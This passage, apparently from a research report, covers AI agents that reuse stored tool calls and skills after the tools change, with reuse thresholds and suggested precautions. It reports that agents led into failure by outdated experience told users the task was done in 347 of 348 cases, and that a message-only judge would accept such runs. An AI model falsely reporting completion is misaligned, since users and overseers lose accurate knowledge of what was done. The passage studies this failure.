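We can calculate the storage rule's threshold from these results. With incomplete documentation, valid experience adds 37 points and outdated experience subtracts 40, so the threshold is 40 / (37 + 40), or about 52%. With complete documentation, agents do well without experience, so valid experience adds at most 12 points and the threshold is at least 76%.

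If a tool has a 2% chance of changing each week, the chance that it hasn't changed falls below 76% after 14 weeks and below 52% after 33. A developer should therefore retire or recheck stored calls sooner when the documentation is good.

Agents rarely discovered the problem themselves. When they had experience of any kind, they searched the documentation before their first change in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation was complete but outdated experience led to a failure, they told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 cases. A judge that reads only this message would accept the run, and a count like SelfSuite's would then credit the outdated lesson with another "help".

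Some code skills stop working within minutes. Hajimiri and colleagues found that the functions from Agent Skill Induction often refer to buttons and fields by temporary ID numbers. These numbers can change when a page reloads, so the rest of the function may click the wrong element.

Telling Xu and colleagues' agents that a tool had changed barely helped. Telling them to read the documentation helped only when the instruction was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Checking the saved result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

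A precaution that takes less work is to store the tool's definition with each procedure and compare it with the current definition before reuse. This would catch a renamed field, but not a reversed priority scale if the definition stayed the same. To catch changes like that, the agent still has to check what the tool saved.
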